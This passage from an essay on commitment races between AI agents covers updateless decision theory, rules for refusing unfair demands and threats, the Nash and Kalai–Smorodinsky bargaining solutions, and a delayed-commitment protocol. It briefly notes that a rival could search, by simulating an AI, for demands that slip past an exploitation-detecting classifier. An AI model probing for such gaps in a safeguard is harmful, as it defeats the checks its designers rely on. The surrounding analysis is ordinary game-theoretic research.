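Dai had already tried to let the agent choose its own stopping time. *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* reproduces the 2011 mailing-list message in which he described the idea. He was responding to the prisoner's dilemma in which agent A has 10¹⁰⁰ steps to decide, and agent B, which has vastly more, works out A's move and then defects.

Dai thought that A should rewrite itself as a program, which he called K, instead of choosing a move directly. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. If B works out that A will do this, it can also work out that A will defect unless B becomes K in time. B then has a reason to become K too, and its extra computing power does no harm.

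UDT2 is a decision theory meant to produce this behaviour by having the agent choose both which program to become and how long to think first. In Dai's sketch, the agent regularly interrupts its reasoning to consider what would happen if it became each possible program at that moment. It always has the option to think for another period and then consider the question again. It takes whichever option looks best.

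Two of Dai's earlier puzzles show why an agent should choose how long to think as well as what to do. In the first, a predictor simulates the player for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills the closed box only if the simulated player has decided by then to take only that box. The real player has 10²⁰⁰ free steps, but must decide within the first 10¹⁰⁰ to get the money. In the second, the predictor spends 10¹⁰⁰ steps, using any shortcut it can find, guessing which of a million boxes the player will pick, and then puts a million dollars in every other box. The player has slightly more steps than the predictor, and does better if its choice depends on a computation too long for the predictor to finish or shortcut. A fast AI might need to decide early in the first game and late in the second.

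UDT2 doesn't remove the problem of choosing n, because the agent has to use its early beliefs to decide whether to keep thinking. Demski points out that these beliefs must at least be good enough for the agent to recognise how bad they are. An agent that is overconfident at the first interruption will stop there. Policy selection has much the same weakness, since the agent can choose a policy of waiting but will do so only if waiting looks best given its early beliefs. Dai was not very happy with UDT2 when he reposted the message.

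### When both sides are updateless

An updateless agent has an advantage over best-responders, which adjust to whatever policy it chooses. Two updateless agents don't have this advantage over each other. Each wants to settle its policy before it looks at the other's, and Demski compares this to two people who try to coordinate by writing down their decisions without peeking. He calls it "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The agents also have to choose whole policies, which is harder than choosing single actions, and they have less time to do it.

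Two such agents could try to agree by asking what they would both have wanted before they knew their own positions. Demski objects that they can't be sure they have set aside the same knowledge, so each may be judging fairness from a different prior.

Differences in speed may make this worse. Under the logarithm rule, the slower AI chooses its policy after 20 steps and the faster one after 30, so the slower one might count as earlier in logical time. Demski expected the outcome to change a lot when agents use different values of n, but didn't work out how.

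In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai listed commitment races in logical time among the problems that his theory had uncovered but not solved. One reply described a different kind of learning agent, which first tries for its best possible outcome and gradually lowers its demands until it finds something it can get. Two such agents reach an efficient bargain if they lower their demands at similar rates. If the rates differ greatly, one agent may end up with no more than it could have secured on its own. In Chicken, the agent that concedes more slowly is more likely to go straight. On this account, a fast thinker gains nothing from its speed if it also concedes quickly. The reply's writer admitted that parts of the idea were half-baked.

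### Whether an updateless agent has anything to fear from information

Yudkowsky objected to Soto's picture of updateless agents that are afraid to learn. He argued that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless some perverse agent would punish it for knowing something, even at a loss to itself. When an updateless agent learns a fact, it reacts as its past self would have wanted, so the agent in counterfactual mugging can look at the coin, or calculate the digit of pi, and still pay.

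Soto agreed, and said the frightened agent was a caricature for illustration. An updateless agent can learn any fact and let its actions depend on it, but it has to decide from its prior which facts may affect which actions. A filter on news about rivals has the same difficulty. Soto sees no rule that settles this for every prior, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

Yudkowsky seems right about an agent that has already chosen its policy. After step n, more information can't hurt it by its own standards, so a fast AI can safely keep learning without limit. Soto worries about the thinking before the choice, when anything the agent works out can change which policy it picks. The agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

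An agent can also do badly while following its prior perfectly. In an exchange titled *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, a reader was surprised that an updateless agent could end up with a bad outcome that was predictable in advance. Soto answered that the agent can't predict this outcome from its own prior, and that it chooses the policy because the policy looks good under that prior. For example, the two blindfolded drivers crash because each expects the other to swerve.

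Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be clever enough to coordinate anyway. Soto doubts that most of them will settle on the same neatly defined degree of updatelessness. Agents that stake everything on their priors may also fail to survive, much as gamblers who bet too heavily tend to go broke even when the odds favour them. But agents that update on everything may lose most of what they have to bullies, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

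### Updating on computations but not on observations

One of Soto's readers proposed that the agent update on everything it calculates and be updateless about everything it observes. It would then have no reason to avoid thinking clearly, so the reader expected commitment races to end reasonably. The agent would still pay when a real coin lands heads. It would refuse to pay when the coin is a digit of pi that it has already calculated, but the reader doubted that such cases are common.

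If this worked, it would help fast AIs a great deal, because no amount of private thinking could weaken their position. Demski leaned in a similar direction in 2019, writing that being updateless still seems right for observations but doesn't seem to make sense for logic and mathematics. He was uncomfortable, though, with treating the two so differently.

Soto raised two objections. First, philosophers have long doubted that there is a sharp line between facts about the world and facts that follow from reasoning alone. An AI that reads a rival's program and then works out what the rival will do has learned something by both routes. Second, and more importantly, other agents might not follow the rule, and an AI that acts on its calculations loses if some of them are willing to exploit that.

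The demand game supports this objection, because the AI that ends up with $1 already follows the proposed rule. The reader was willing to accept some losses of this kind, and suggested that an agent could limit them with ordinary commitments, such as building another agent that won't give in. Soto replied that the agent would have to choose those commitments before it had thought much, which brings back the original problem.

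### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent that chooses its policy early may do so before an important possibility has occurred to it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that such an agent should revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility. It asks what probability it should have assigned to that possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best under the corrected prior.

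They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which a predictor foresees Alice's policy and moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she goes straight, −1 if it goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor goes straight unless it foresees that Alice will go straight whatever it does, in which case it swerves. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight.

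Let c be the probability that the predictor is crazy. A policy of always going straight is worth −10c to Alice. A policy of swerving when the predictor goes straight is worth −1, because normal predictors will then go straight too. Alice should therefore always go straight only if c is below one in ten.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She decides always to go straight and is sure that the predictor will swerve, but it goes straight too. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her policy and crashes. If she is open-minded, she realizes that some predictors might be crazy and asks what probability she should have given this at the start. She still goes straight if her answer is 5%, but swerves if it is 20%. The predictor's move only brings the possibility to her attention, whereas an ordinary agent would also treat it as evidence that this particular predictor is crazy.

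A normal predictor that foresees Alice settling on 20% can exploit her by going straight, so that she swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can't both follow the policy that is best by its corrected prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer to follow the best policy.

Kokotajlo objected that this leaves the race in place, because agents would hurry to do crazy things to change one another's priors. A blackmailer could threaten an open-minded agent, wait for its awareness to grow, and watch it give in. The proposal's defenders answered that others can gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start.

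That answer seems right for Alice, as long as her corrected prior is accurate. If a fifth of predictors are crazy, she loses 2 on average by holding firm and 1 by being open-minded, so she is better off being exploited. But if a rival's stunt leads her to settle on 20% when only 5% are crazy, she loses 1 on average by being open-minded, when she would have lost only 0.5 by holding firm. Rivals therefore have a reason to make strange behaviour look more common than it is, and the proposal doesn't say how an agent should set its priors.

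Open-mindedness makes a small n less dangerous, because the agent can repair some of its omissions later. It also lets a fast AI benefit from thinking after it chooses a policy, since before meeting anyone it may think of crazy predictors and many other things it had missed. But Macé and colleagues leave aside uncertainty about logic and mathematics, which is much of what extra thinking resolves. They also list reasons why an open-minded agent might prefer to close its mind. For example, a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An agent in a race would then be under pressure to close its mind early.

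### An agent that keeps learning, but slowly

Demski took up the idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), which questions whether an agent should ever fix its prior for good. He imagines a mugger who returns every week, always about the same coin toss. An ordinary updateless agent pays $100 every week, forever, because it would have received $10,000 a week if the coin had landed the other way. Many people would happily pay the first few times but probably feel foolish by the hundredth week, perhaps more so if a digit of pi replaced the coin toss.

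A broad prior causes a stranger problem. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it may live either on Earth or in a world of lizards who richly reward agents for updating. However much evidence it sees that it is on Earth, it will refuse to pay the mugger there because it wants to please lizards that don't exist. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but such a prior is likely to include many imaginary worlds that distort its choices in this way.

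As a remedy, Demski suggests an agent that follows the policy that looked best given its beliefs at some earlier time, with that earlier time moving steadily forward. The agent is updateless about recent news but eventually takes every fact into account. At some point it stops paying the weekly mugger and stops caring about the lizards. He offers this more to show what ordinary updatelessness lacks than as a rule every agent ought to follow.

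The agent then has to choose how far its policy should lag behind its knowledge, and thinking faster can do harm here. Suppose an AI refuses a threat until it updates on it 100 million steps later. At a thousand steps a second, a blackmailer would have to keep up the threat for more than a day, but at a million steps a second, the AI would give in after 100 seconds. Its designers could measure the lag in days instead, but the faster AI would then learn a great deal each day that its policy couldn't yet take into account.

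According to a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the original proposal allowed an agent to revise its prior in two ways, by noticing new possibilities and by reflecting on how it should set priors. Demski argues for the second. Suppose designers want to give an AI humanity's prior but can't tell which of two candidates is correct, and the wrong one would lead to disaster. They would want the AI to find out which is right and act on the answer, even if they otherwise favoured updatelessness. People are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

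The standard reply is that an agent that updates will later wish it hadn't, and so will rewrite itself to be updateless. Demski answered in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents wouldn't rewrite themselves too. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results on when expected utility maximizers keep their properties over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory. Such results bear on whether an agent would stay updateless, but an agent that never wants to change its policy may still have chosen it after too few or too many steps.

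## A bargainer that usually refuses unfair demands

Committing early to a large demand helps only if the other side gives in. In the comments on Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, Yudkowsky argued that a sensible bargainer won't give in reliably enough, so commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when a rival looks committed. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide and get nothing if they don't agree. One thinks $5 each is fair, and the other demands $6. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the first agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The second agent then gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for a fair share.

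Committing earlier doesn't help the demander. The responder considers only the size of the demand, so a demand for $6 earns the same on average no matter how early the demander committed to it. If every bargainer responded this way, and everyone knew it, a fast thinker would have no reason to cut its thinking short to commit sooner.

The same calculation works for any demand. If the demander's fair share is F and the responder accepts a demand for d with probability q, the demander averages q × d. The responder can keep this average below F by setting q below F/d. If the fair share is $5, the responder must accept a demand for $9 less than 5/9 of the time, or about 56%. A human who demands $9 from a superintelligence with this policy averages a little under $5, instead of the $9 they would get from a best-responder.

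The responder loses money under this policy whenever someone makes an unfair demand anyway. Against a demand for $9, it averages about $0.56 instead of the $1 it would get by accepting. Refusing every unfair demand would lose it even more, and two agents that did so would get nothing if one thought its fair share was $5 and the other thought the first agent's share was $4.99.

People refuse unfair offers more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. In the laboratory version of the game, one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or refuse. *Ultimatum Game*, a reference article that sets out the rule, lists acceptance rates from one study.

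| Proposer keeps | Upper limit under the rule | People accept | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

One possible reason is that some bargainers always give in. If refusers accept a $6 demand 83% of the time, it earns $4.98 on average, just under the $5 from a fair demand. It becomes profitable once about 2% of bargainers always give in and the demander can't tell which ones they are. Refusers can make up for this by refusing more often, but only up to a point. If half of all bargainers always give in, the rest have to accept $6 demands less than 67% of the time and $9 demands less than 11% of the time. If more than 5/9 always give in, demanding $9 is profitable even when everyone else always refuses.

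The rule also changes the timing model, where a hasty claim of 8 was worth 7.2 against a careful rival that gave in. If the careful rival instead follows the rule and accepts the claim just under 62.5% of the time, haste is worth only about 4.5. That is less than the 5 each AI gets if both are careful, so neither has a reason to hurry if it expects the other to be careful. But if the rival hurries, a careful AI averages about 1.1, and it would have got 2 by hurrying as well. Being careful is therefore better only if the AI is at least 64% sure that its rival will be careful too. The rule removes the incentive to exploit a careful rival, but an AI may still hurry because it is worried that its rival will.

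### Threats that hurt both sides

Samin (2024), in *How to Give in to Threats*, extended the rule from dividing money to games in general. Suppose a threatener gets D if the target gives in, R if the target refuses, and F from a fair outcome. The target gives in with a probability q that keeps the threatener's expected payoff, qD + (1 − q)R, below F, so q must be below (F − R)/(D − R).

In the game of Chicken described earlier, a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel gets +1 if the other swerves and −10 if they crash, while a fair outcome gives each driver 0. The other driver should therefore swerve slightly less than 10/11 of the time, or about 91%, so that throwing out the wheel is worth less on average than the fair outcome. Swerving at that rate gives the other driver an average of about −1.8, compared with −1 for always swerving and −10 for never swerving.

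The rule is this lenient only because the driver who made the threat would lose so much in a crash. If a blackmailer demands $100 and would lose only $1 by carrying out the threat, the rule requires the target to give in less than 1% of the time. The target also has to know roughly what the threatener could gain and lose. If the target has no idea, Samin advises refusing.

Some demands look like threats but aren't. A bank that will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is just acting in its own interests, and the owner would be unwise to ignore it. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew much the same distinction in 1984. He called an announcement a warning if carrying it out would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker, and a threat if it would be worse for both.

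Parfit imagined people who can see one another's dispositions and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them could gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who carries out every threat even when doing so is worse for him. The others would believe his threats and give in, even if that meant becoming his slaves. They could protect themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", because he would see that threatening them gained him nothing.

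In his example, two people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work by threatening to blow up the island. The slave can't escape by killing him, because the bomb will go off unless the threat-fulfiller regularly dials a secret number. The slave instead gains freedom by becoming a threat-ignorer. Later, the threat-fulfiller forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and the threat-fulfiller sets off the bomb, killing them both.

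Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut, because refusing was disastrous for the former slave and better for no one.

Refusing only some of the time makes such a disaster much less likely. Suppose the threat-fulfiller values the coconut at 1 and his own life at 10,000. The former slave needs to refuse only slightly more than one in 10,000 threats to make them unprofitable. If the threat-fulfiller forgets this and makes a threat anyway, the former slave will almost certainly just lose a coconut. But the risk grows with the demand. If the threat-fulfiller wants a year of labour worth 1,000 to him, the former slave has to refuse about one time in eleven.

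### Two careful bargainers who disagree about fairness

Yudkowsky's rule takes the fair share as given. In Kokotajlo's story about two AIs locked into war, one AI might regard any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its limit. Economists have defended both solutions as ways to divide the gains from an agreement, and the two can differ a lot.

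Suppose AIs A and B have to divide ten hours of computer time. A can use all ten, but B has only five hours of work to run. Each hour of work is worth one unit, and if they don't reach an agreement, neither gets anything. The possible payoffs, with A's listed first, form a region with corners at (0, 0), (0, 5), (5, 5) and (10, 0).

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. If they use all ten hours and B gets y, the product is y(10 − y). This rises until y reaches 5, which is also the most that B can use. The solution is therefore (5, 5).

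The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of the most each could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A could get at most 10 and B at most 5, so A must get twice as much as B. If B gets y, then 2y + y = 10, and the solution is about (6.67, 3.33), which gives each AI two-thirds of its maximum.

Supporters of each solution have a good argument against the other. If B had ten hours of work, both solutions would give the AIs 5 each. Reducing B's workload to five hours removes only outcomes that neither solution would have picked, so supporters of the Nash solution see no reason for B's share to fall, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution cuts it to 3.33.

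Now suppose engineers find a way to run some of the jobs together, so that A can get 10 while B gets 4. For any given payoff to A, B could now get at least as much as before. But because 10 × 4 is more than 5 × 5, the Nash solution moves to (10, 4), and B's payoff falls from 5 to 4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead raises B's payoff from 3.33 to about 4.29. No solution can avoid both problems if it also treats identical bargainers alike, wastes nothing and does not depend on the units used to measure payoffs.

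In the original ten-hour example, say B holds to the Nash solution and A demands 6.67 hours. B thinks 5 is fair for A, so it accepts slightly less than 5/6.67 = 75% of the time. A averages just under 5 hours and B about 2.5, so about a quarter of the value is lost even though neither rushed to commit. If B makes the demand instead, it asks for 5 hours. A thinks B deserves only 3.33, so it accepts just under two-thirds of the time, and each averages about 3.33.

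That is still far better than a war, and smaller disagreements lose less of the value. If one side demands 5.10 and the other thinks 5 is fair, they lose only about 2%.

They might also lose less when they disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness*, proposed an earlier version of the rule that needs no randomness. An agent accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. For example, if 12 each is fair and failure to agree leaves 8 each, the agent refuses to take 9 while the other side gets 14, but it can accept 10 while the other side gets 11. The other side therefore gains nothing by insisting on a self-serving idea of fairness.

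In a comment, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side what the other considers its fair share. A would then get 5 hours and B would get 3.33, leaving 1.67 hours unused. A does at least as well as it would by making its demand and risking B's refusal, and B does better by 0.83. However, A's idea of fairness now affects only B's payoff, so A could claim that B deserves even less, or threaten to, without losing anything. Another commenter therefore preferred Yudkowsky's version, in which each step away from a fair outcome leaves both sides worse off.

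A bargaining method may have to allow some waste to keep agents honest. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Armstrong had already proved that any method that always avoids waste gives agents a reason to lie about what they want.

Repeated offers cause a different problem. Suppose an agent applies the $10 rule separately to each offer, and a rival demands $9, then $8, and so on down to $5 until the agent accepts. The first demand alone earns the rival about $5 on average, and each refusal gives it another chance, so it averages about $8.33 in total. Speed matters again because a faster rival can make more offers before a deadline.

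The agent could make its first refusal final, even if the next offer is fair. But then it would lose a good deal whenever a rival had really learned something and come back with a better offer. In Samin's discussion with readers, one suggestion was to reject all early offers and make counteroffers until the rival reaches its best offer, then apply the rule once. The agent would still have to judge which offer was the last.

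### Whether rivals will adapt to the rule

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that the rule solves bargaining only if one of two assumptions holds, and doubts both. The first is that nearly all capable agents adopt the rule and agree on what is fair. The second is that the other side treats the rule as fixed and chooses its best response to it.

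The second assumption is odd because a refuser doesn't treat its rival's policy as fixed. It holds firm so that rivals will adapt, and a rival may hold firm for the same reason. Soto made a similar objection to Yudkowsky directly. Suppose B thinks that $6 out of $10 is fair for itself and demands it whatever A does. A averages $3.33 by following the rule and gets $4 by giving in. B's stubbornness thus gives A a reason to adopt B's idea of fairness, just as the rule was meant to give B a reason to adopt A's. Soto pointed out that B could also deliberately punish A more harshly the further apart their ideas of fairness are.

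In this example, B loses only a few cents on average by persisting with $6 instead of asking for $5, while A loses $0.67 on average by refusing one time in six instead of giving in. A can increase B's loss by refusing more often, but that also increases A's own loss.

Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences won't play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and the one with the higher level gets $9. He expects smart agents to bargain in a way that gives neither side a reason to become more sophisticated than the other. If a rival insisted on such a game, he would refuse any offer below $9, no matter how sophisticated the rival was.

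Soto accepted that a superintelligence could do this, but asked why most of them would. The principle that nobody should gain by outsmarting the other is itself an idea of fairness, and agents might not share it. For example, a young superintelligence might believe that most others are simulating it and will adapt to whatever it does, which would give it a reason to be stubborn. Yudkowsky also loses the dollar he could have had when he refuses.

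Soto and DiGiovanni seem right that the rule can't make a rival adapt. It can only make an unfair demand unprofitable for a rival that expects refusal. Whether a rival expects refusal depends on its beliefs about the agents it will meet, so the rule makes speed irrelevant only if agents already widely expect others to refuse.

DiGiovanni also objects to a procedure from the 2013 post in which each side answers a rejected offer with one that is slightly worse for both, until their offers meet. A hostile AI, Clippy, might expect a well-meaning one, Friendly, to back down if they have no such procedure, and might not mind conflict much. Clippy might also fear that Friendly will demand more once conflict is less harmful, and so refuse to take part. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is harder to verify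 than most promises.

Wei Dai objected that nobody knows how to derive the rule from a general theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, couldn't turn that reasoning into a decision theory, even informally. Dai also thought it plausible that there is no better answer than for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as they can. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have.

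*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes Yudkowsky's 2013 idea for any number of players. But it assumes each player has a set of outcomes that the player regards as fair, and doesn't explain where those sets come from or why two players' sets would match.

The missing theory matters in practice because an agent has to recognise when the rule applies. The rule shouldn't make an agent refuse a small harvest or stay in the path of a boulder, since refusal can't influence a field or a boulder. Samin answers that the rule covers a boulder only if someone made or sent it to influence the agent's response. Rivals then have a reason to disguise their demands as facts of nature, and the agent needs some way to tell the two apart.

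Kokotajlo accepted that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these cases well. He worried that people might build an AI that only best-responds, or that an AI might pick up the habit early on, while it is still naive. He was still fairly optimistic, because the reward for bullying shrinks as more agents have defences against exploitation. He argued that AIs, like people, are unlikely to start out as pure best-responders unless someone designs them that way, and that their training or history will probably give them some of these defences. They can also learn from human cultures, which have tested many ideas of fairness among people with conflicting interests.

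Kokotajlo suggested using a classifier that detects exploitation and stops the AI from going along with it. A rival with enough computing power might search for a demand that the classifier misses, perhaps by testing offers on a simulation of the AI. Kokotajlo thought an AI facing such a rival would probably be in serious trouble anyway.

Dai was less hopeful, because people are often bad at resisting threats. Governments negotiate with terrorists, for example, and an AI that learned from people or deferred to them might be no better. Kokotajlo replied that most people would pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. That is a good reply for societies with a government, but it is less reassuring about the first AIs to bargain with one another, which may have no authority above them to enforce the rules.

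### Whether longer thought would produce agreement

More thought can settle some disputes about fairness. Suppose A and B both favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but A thinks B has five hours of work and B thinks it has ten. A demands 6.67 and B considers 5 fair, so they lose a quarter of the value, as before. This time they can resolve the disagreement by checking B's workload, and a faster AI can do that sooner. One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that AIs commit only to a procedure of first agreeing on the facts and then applying a solution such as Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky. The reader acknowledged that the AIs would still need to agree on which solution to use.

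Economists have studied that choice as a bargaining problem of its own. Van Damme was the first to do so, according to *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012). In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986), each player picks a solution and demands what it recommends. If the demands conflict, the players rule out every outcome that gives someone more than they asked for, then apply their solutions to what is left.

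In the computer example, A uses Kalai–Smorodinsky and first demands 6.67, while B uses Nash and demands 5. The procedure then rules out outcomes that give A more than 6.67. This lowers A's maximum from 10 to 6.67, so its solution now gives it only 5.71. A then demands 5.33 and 5.16, and its demands keep falling towards 5. B demands 5 every time and gets it, so A gains nothing by using Kalai–Smorodinsky instead of Nash. Van Damme proved that, among solutions that meet a few standard conditions, only Nash is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem under this procedure.

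Careful thinkers would not necessarily converge on Nash, because other procedures lead to other solutions. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) improves on a procedure by Youngsub Chun under which only Kalai–Smorodinsky has this property. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's procedure in another way and gets the egalitarian solution, which gives both sides equal gains. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) present a procedure that leads to Nash if the players can't revise their claims and to Kalai–Smorodinsky if they can make every revision.

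A would prefer a procedure that leads to Kalai–Smorodinsky, and B would prefer one that leads to Nash, so they would face the same conflict if they reasoned about which procedure to use. Nalebuff (2019) observes that human negotiators do much the same when two views of fairness give different answers, with each side picking the one that favours it. He took part in a negotiation over how to split a $5 million saving with a partner 2,000 times as large.

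Further study has not reduced the number of candidate solutions either. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes a family of solutions, with the Nash solution at one extreme. An AI that thought for longer would probably find more solutions it could defend. This might make it more tolerant of a rival's choice but could also give it more ways to justify a large demand.

DiGiovanni gives a more general reason to doubt that capable agents will converge on one way of bargaining. Such agents usually converge on the most effective methods, but the most effective way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet. An AI that has mostly dealt with agents that give in may learn to demand a lot, while one that has mostly dealt with agents that refuse unfair demands learns to ask for a fair share, and both could be reasoning well from their experience. DiGiovanni still expects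 fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because a wider range of agents will accept them, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall.

Agents might also come to share an idea of what is fair by playing together. In the story where Yudkowsky presented his rule, children dividing sweets gradually do this, so they refuse fewer offers. Samin thinks this makes sense among children of the same species but not for an adult bargaining with aliens, who might exploit any willingness to adjust. A reader worried that without such adjustment, refusals in complicated real bargains could waste almost as much as never giving in.

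Adjustment is risky, as the example of A and B shows. When A demands 6.67, B averages 2.5 under the rule, but would get 3.33 every time if it accepted A's idea of fairness. A loses almost nothing by keeping that idea. So if B learns from its payoffs, it will move towards A's view, whether or not A has the better argument.

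## A compulsory waiting period before commitments bind

Bargainers who disagree about fairness could still avoid a collision if they discovered the disagreement while they were free to back down. *Boomerang*, a protocol from a training programme for AI safety researchers, would give them that chance by delaying when every commitment takes effect. An agent publishes its commitment on a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, and can withdraw it until a fixed period has passed. In Chicken, this is as if the steering wheel flew back once after the driver threw it out, so the driver had a last chance to catch it.

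The protocol has three basic rules.

1. Every commitment becomes binding a fixed time after the agent publishes it, and nobody can shorten the wait.
2. Before the wait ends, the agent sends the system a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and it opens the seal afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early gains the power to cancel the commitment.
3. The decision can depend on what another agent decides about its own commitment, but only if that other commitment becomes binding first.

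The seal is a hash, a code that others can later check against the decision but can't turn back into it. With so few possible decisions, a rival could hash each one and look for a match, so the agent adds random text to its decision before hashing it.

### One game of Chicken

In *Boomerang*'s example, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, a driver who swerves loses 20, and both lose 100 if they crash. The waiting period lasts one minute, and the drivers have three minutes before they would collide.

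| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice commits to going straight |
| 0:02 | Bob, who hasn't yet seen this, commits to going straight too |
| 0:53 | Bob sends a sealed decision to withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment |
| 0:55 | Alice sends a sealed decision to keep it |
| 1:01 | Alice's wait ends |
| 1:02 | Bob's wait ends |
| 1:04 | Bob opens his decision |
| 1:07 | Alice opens hers, so her commitment binds and Bob's lapses |

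Bob swerves. With ordinary commitments, neither driver could have turned back after 0:02, and they would have crashed.

Bob's conditional decision is at least as good for him as any other. If Alice keeps her commitment, he loses 20 instead of 100. If she withdraws, he goes straight and gets 10, just as he would have by insisting. He might like to insist to frighten her, but she can't see his sealed decision. Alice can work this out, so she keeps her commitment.

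The protocol therefore prevents crashes that happen because news of a commitment arrives too late. It doesn't remove the reward for publishing first, which is worth 30 to each driver here. The stated aim is one race at the very beginning and none after that.

Suppose the protocol in the timing model settled every collision between two hasty AIs in favour of the one that published first. Each AI would get 8 half the time and 2 half the time, averaging 5 instead of 2. Both would still hurry, but hurrying would no longer destroy any value. A microsecond's lead would still decide who got the 8, whereas batch auctions make such a small lead nearly worthless.

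Hasty commitments can be bad even when they don't conflict, so the protocol's fourth rule lets an agent offer an earlier committer the right to base its decision on a later commitment. The earlier committer can refuse. In a second run of the example, Bob spends part of the minute thinking. At 0:37 he proposes that both drivers stop and that he publicly declare Alice the tougher of the two and pay her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. Alice sends a sealed decision to withdraw if Bob follows through.

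Bob's new commitment doesn't bind until 1:37, so he could still back out after Alice's decision is final. But then her original commitment would stand and he would have to swerve, so he keeps his word. Fast thinking clearly helps here, because a faster Bob is more likely to find such a deal before the minute is up.

### New races and loopholes

A waiting period could easily just postpone the race. If agents could end their own wait early, they would compete to do so. If they could show their final decisions early, they would compete to show that they would not withdraw, so the second rule punishes leaks. Even a sealed decision reveals something through its timing, since an agent that sends one immediately has probably decided to hold firm. *Boomerang* suggests that the system accept sealed decisions only after part of the wait has passed.

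The fourth rule creates a new contest at the end of the minute. Bob would pay Alice almost 20 rather than swerve, so she has a reason to refuse his first offer and wait for a better one. If she refuses just before her deadline, he has no time to reply and they lose the deal. The suggested remedy is to ban late offers and require a short pause before any refusal, so that both sides know which offer is last.

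Some loopholes remain. Bob could announce that he will never withdraw, then pay a reliable third party to seal and submit that decision for him. Nobody else would know the random text, so nobody could cancel the commitment by proving what was inside the seal, but Alice would have good reason to believe him. Bob might also crash deliberately in one game to build a reputation for ruthlessness in later ones. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but would also destroy good reputations. If the system gave new identities only to ruthless agents, rivals would learn to distrust new identities.

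An AI that could predict Bob in detail would cause the same trouble as the third party. It would know his decision without being able to prove it, and a system that timestamps messages can't detect what an agent has worked out privately.

### Commitments made outside the system

The system can impose a wait only on commitments that agents make through it. For the wait to work, other ways of committing must be harder, more expensive or less convincing. *Boomerang* presents ensuring this as probably the hardest part of the proposal.

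A reader objected in the comments that a commitment works only because the other side knows that nothing can change it. If Alice can revoke her commitment, the reader argued, it is only a statement of intent, and she would do better to make a real one. The reader added that people can already make binding commitments without the protocol, for instance by leaving their money at home. A defender of the protocol replied that Alice gives up nothing by using it, because Bob can't make her withdraw and her commitment becomes binding while he can still give way.

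That reply is right if both drivers stay inside the system. But suppose that at 0:03 Bob visibly throws out a real steering wheel. Alice can still withdraw until 1:01, and if she is a best-responder she will, because she would rather lose 20 than 100. A commenter on Macé and colleagues' open-mindedness proposal noted in general that being able to revoke a commitment hurts the first mover if the opponent commits in the meantime. Bob gains 30 by leaving the system, so the protocol works on him only if leaving carries a penalty of more than 30. If the penalty is smaller, Alice should leave before he does, and they are back in the original race.

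The proposal is to start with a few of the most important participants and hope that the rest follow, because a commitment system is more useful when everyone else uses it. Members could then penalise those who bind themselves outside the system. But imposing penalties would burden the members who do it, so each would rather leave it to the others. It would also help to start early, before anyone knows who will have the advantage in committing.

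This seems a lot to ask of AIs that may be able to bind themselves with almost no effort by rewriting their own code. But if the shared system were the only trusted way for a rival to check the new code, an AI would still lose a lot by leaving it.

### How long the wait should be

The wait has to be long enough for the slower side to notice a conflict, understand it and decide what to do. In one minute, an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as people can do almost 17 hours of human thinking, while a human team would barely have time to open a document.

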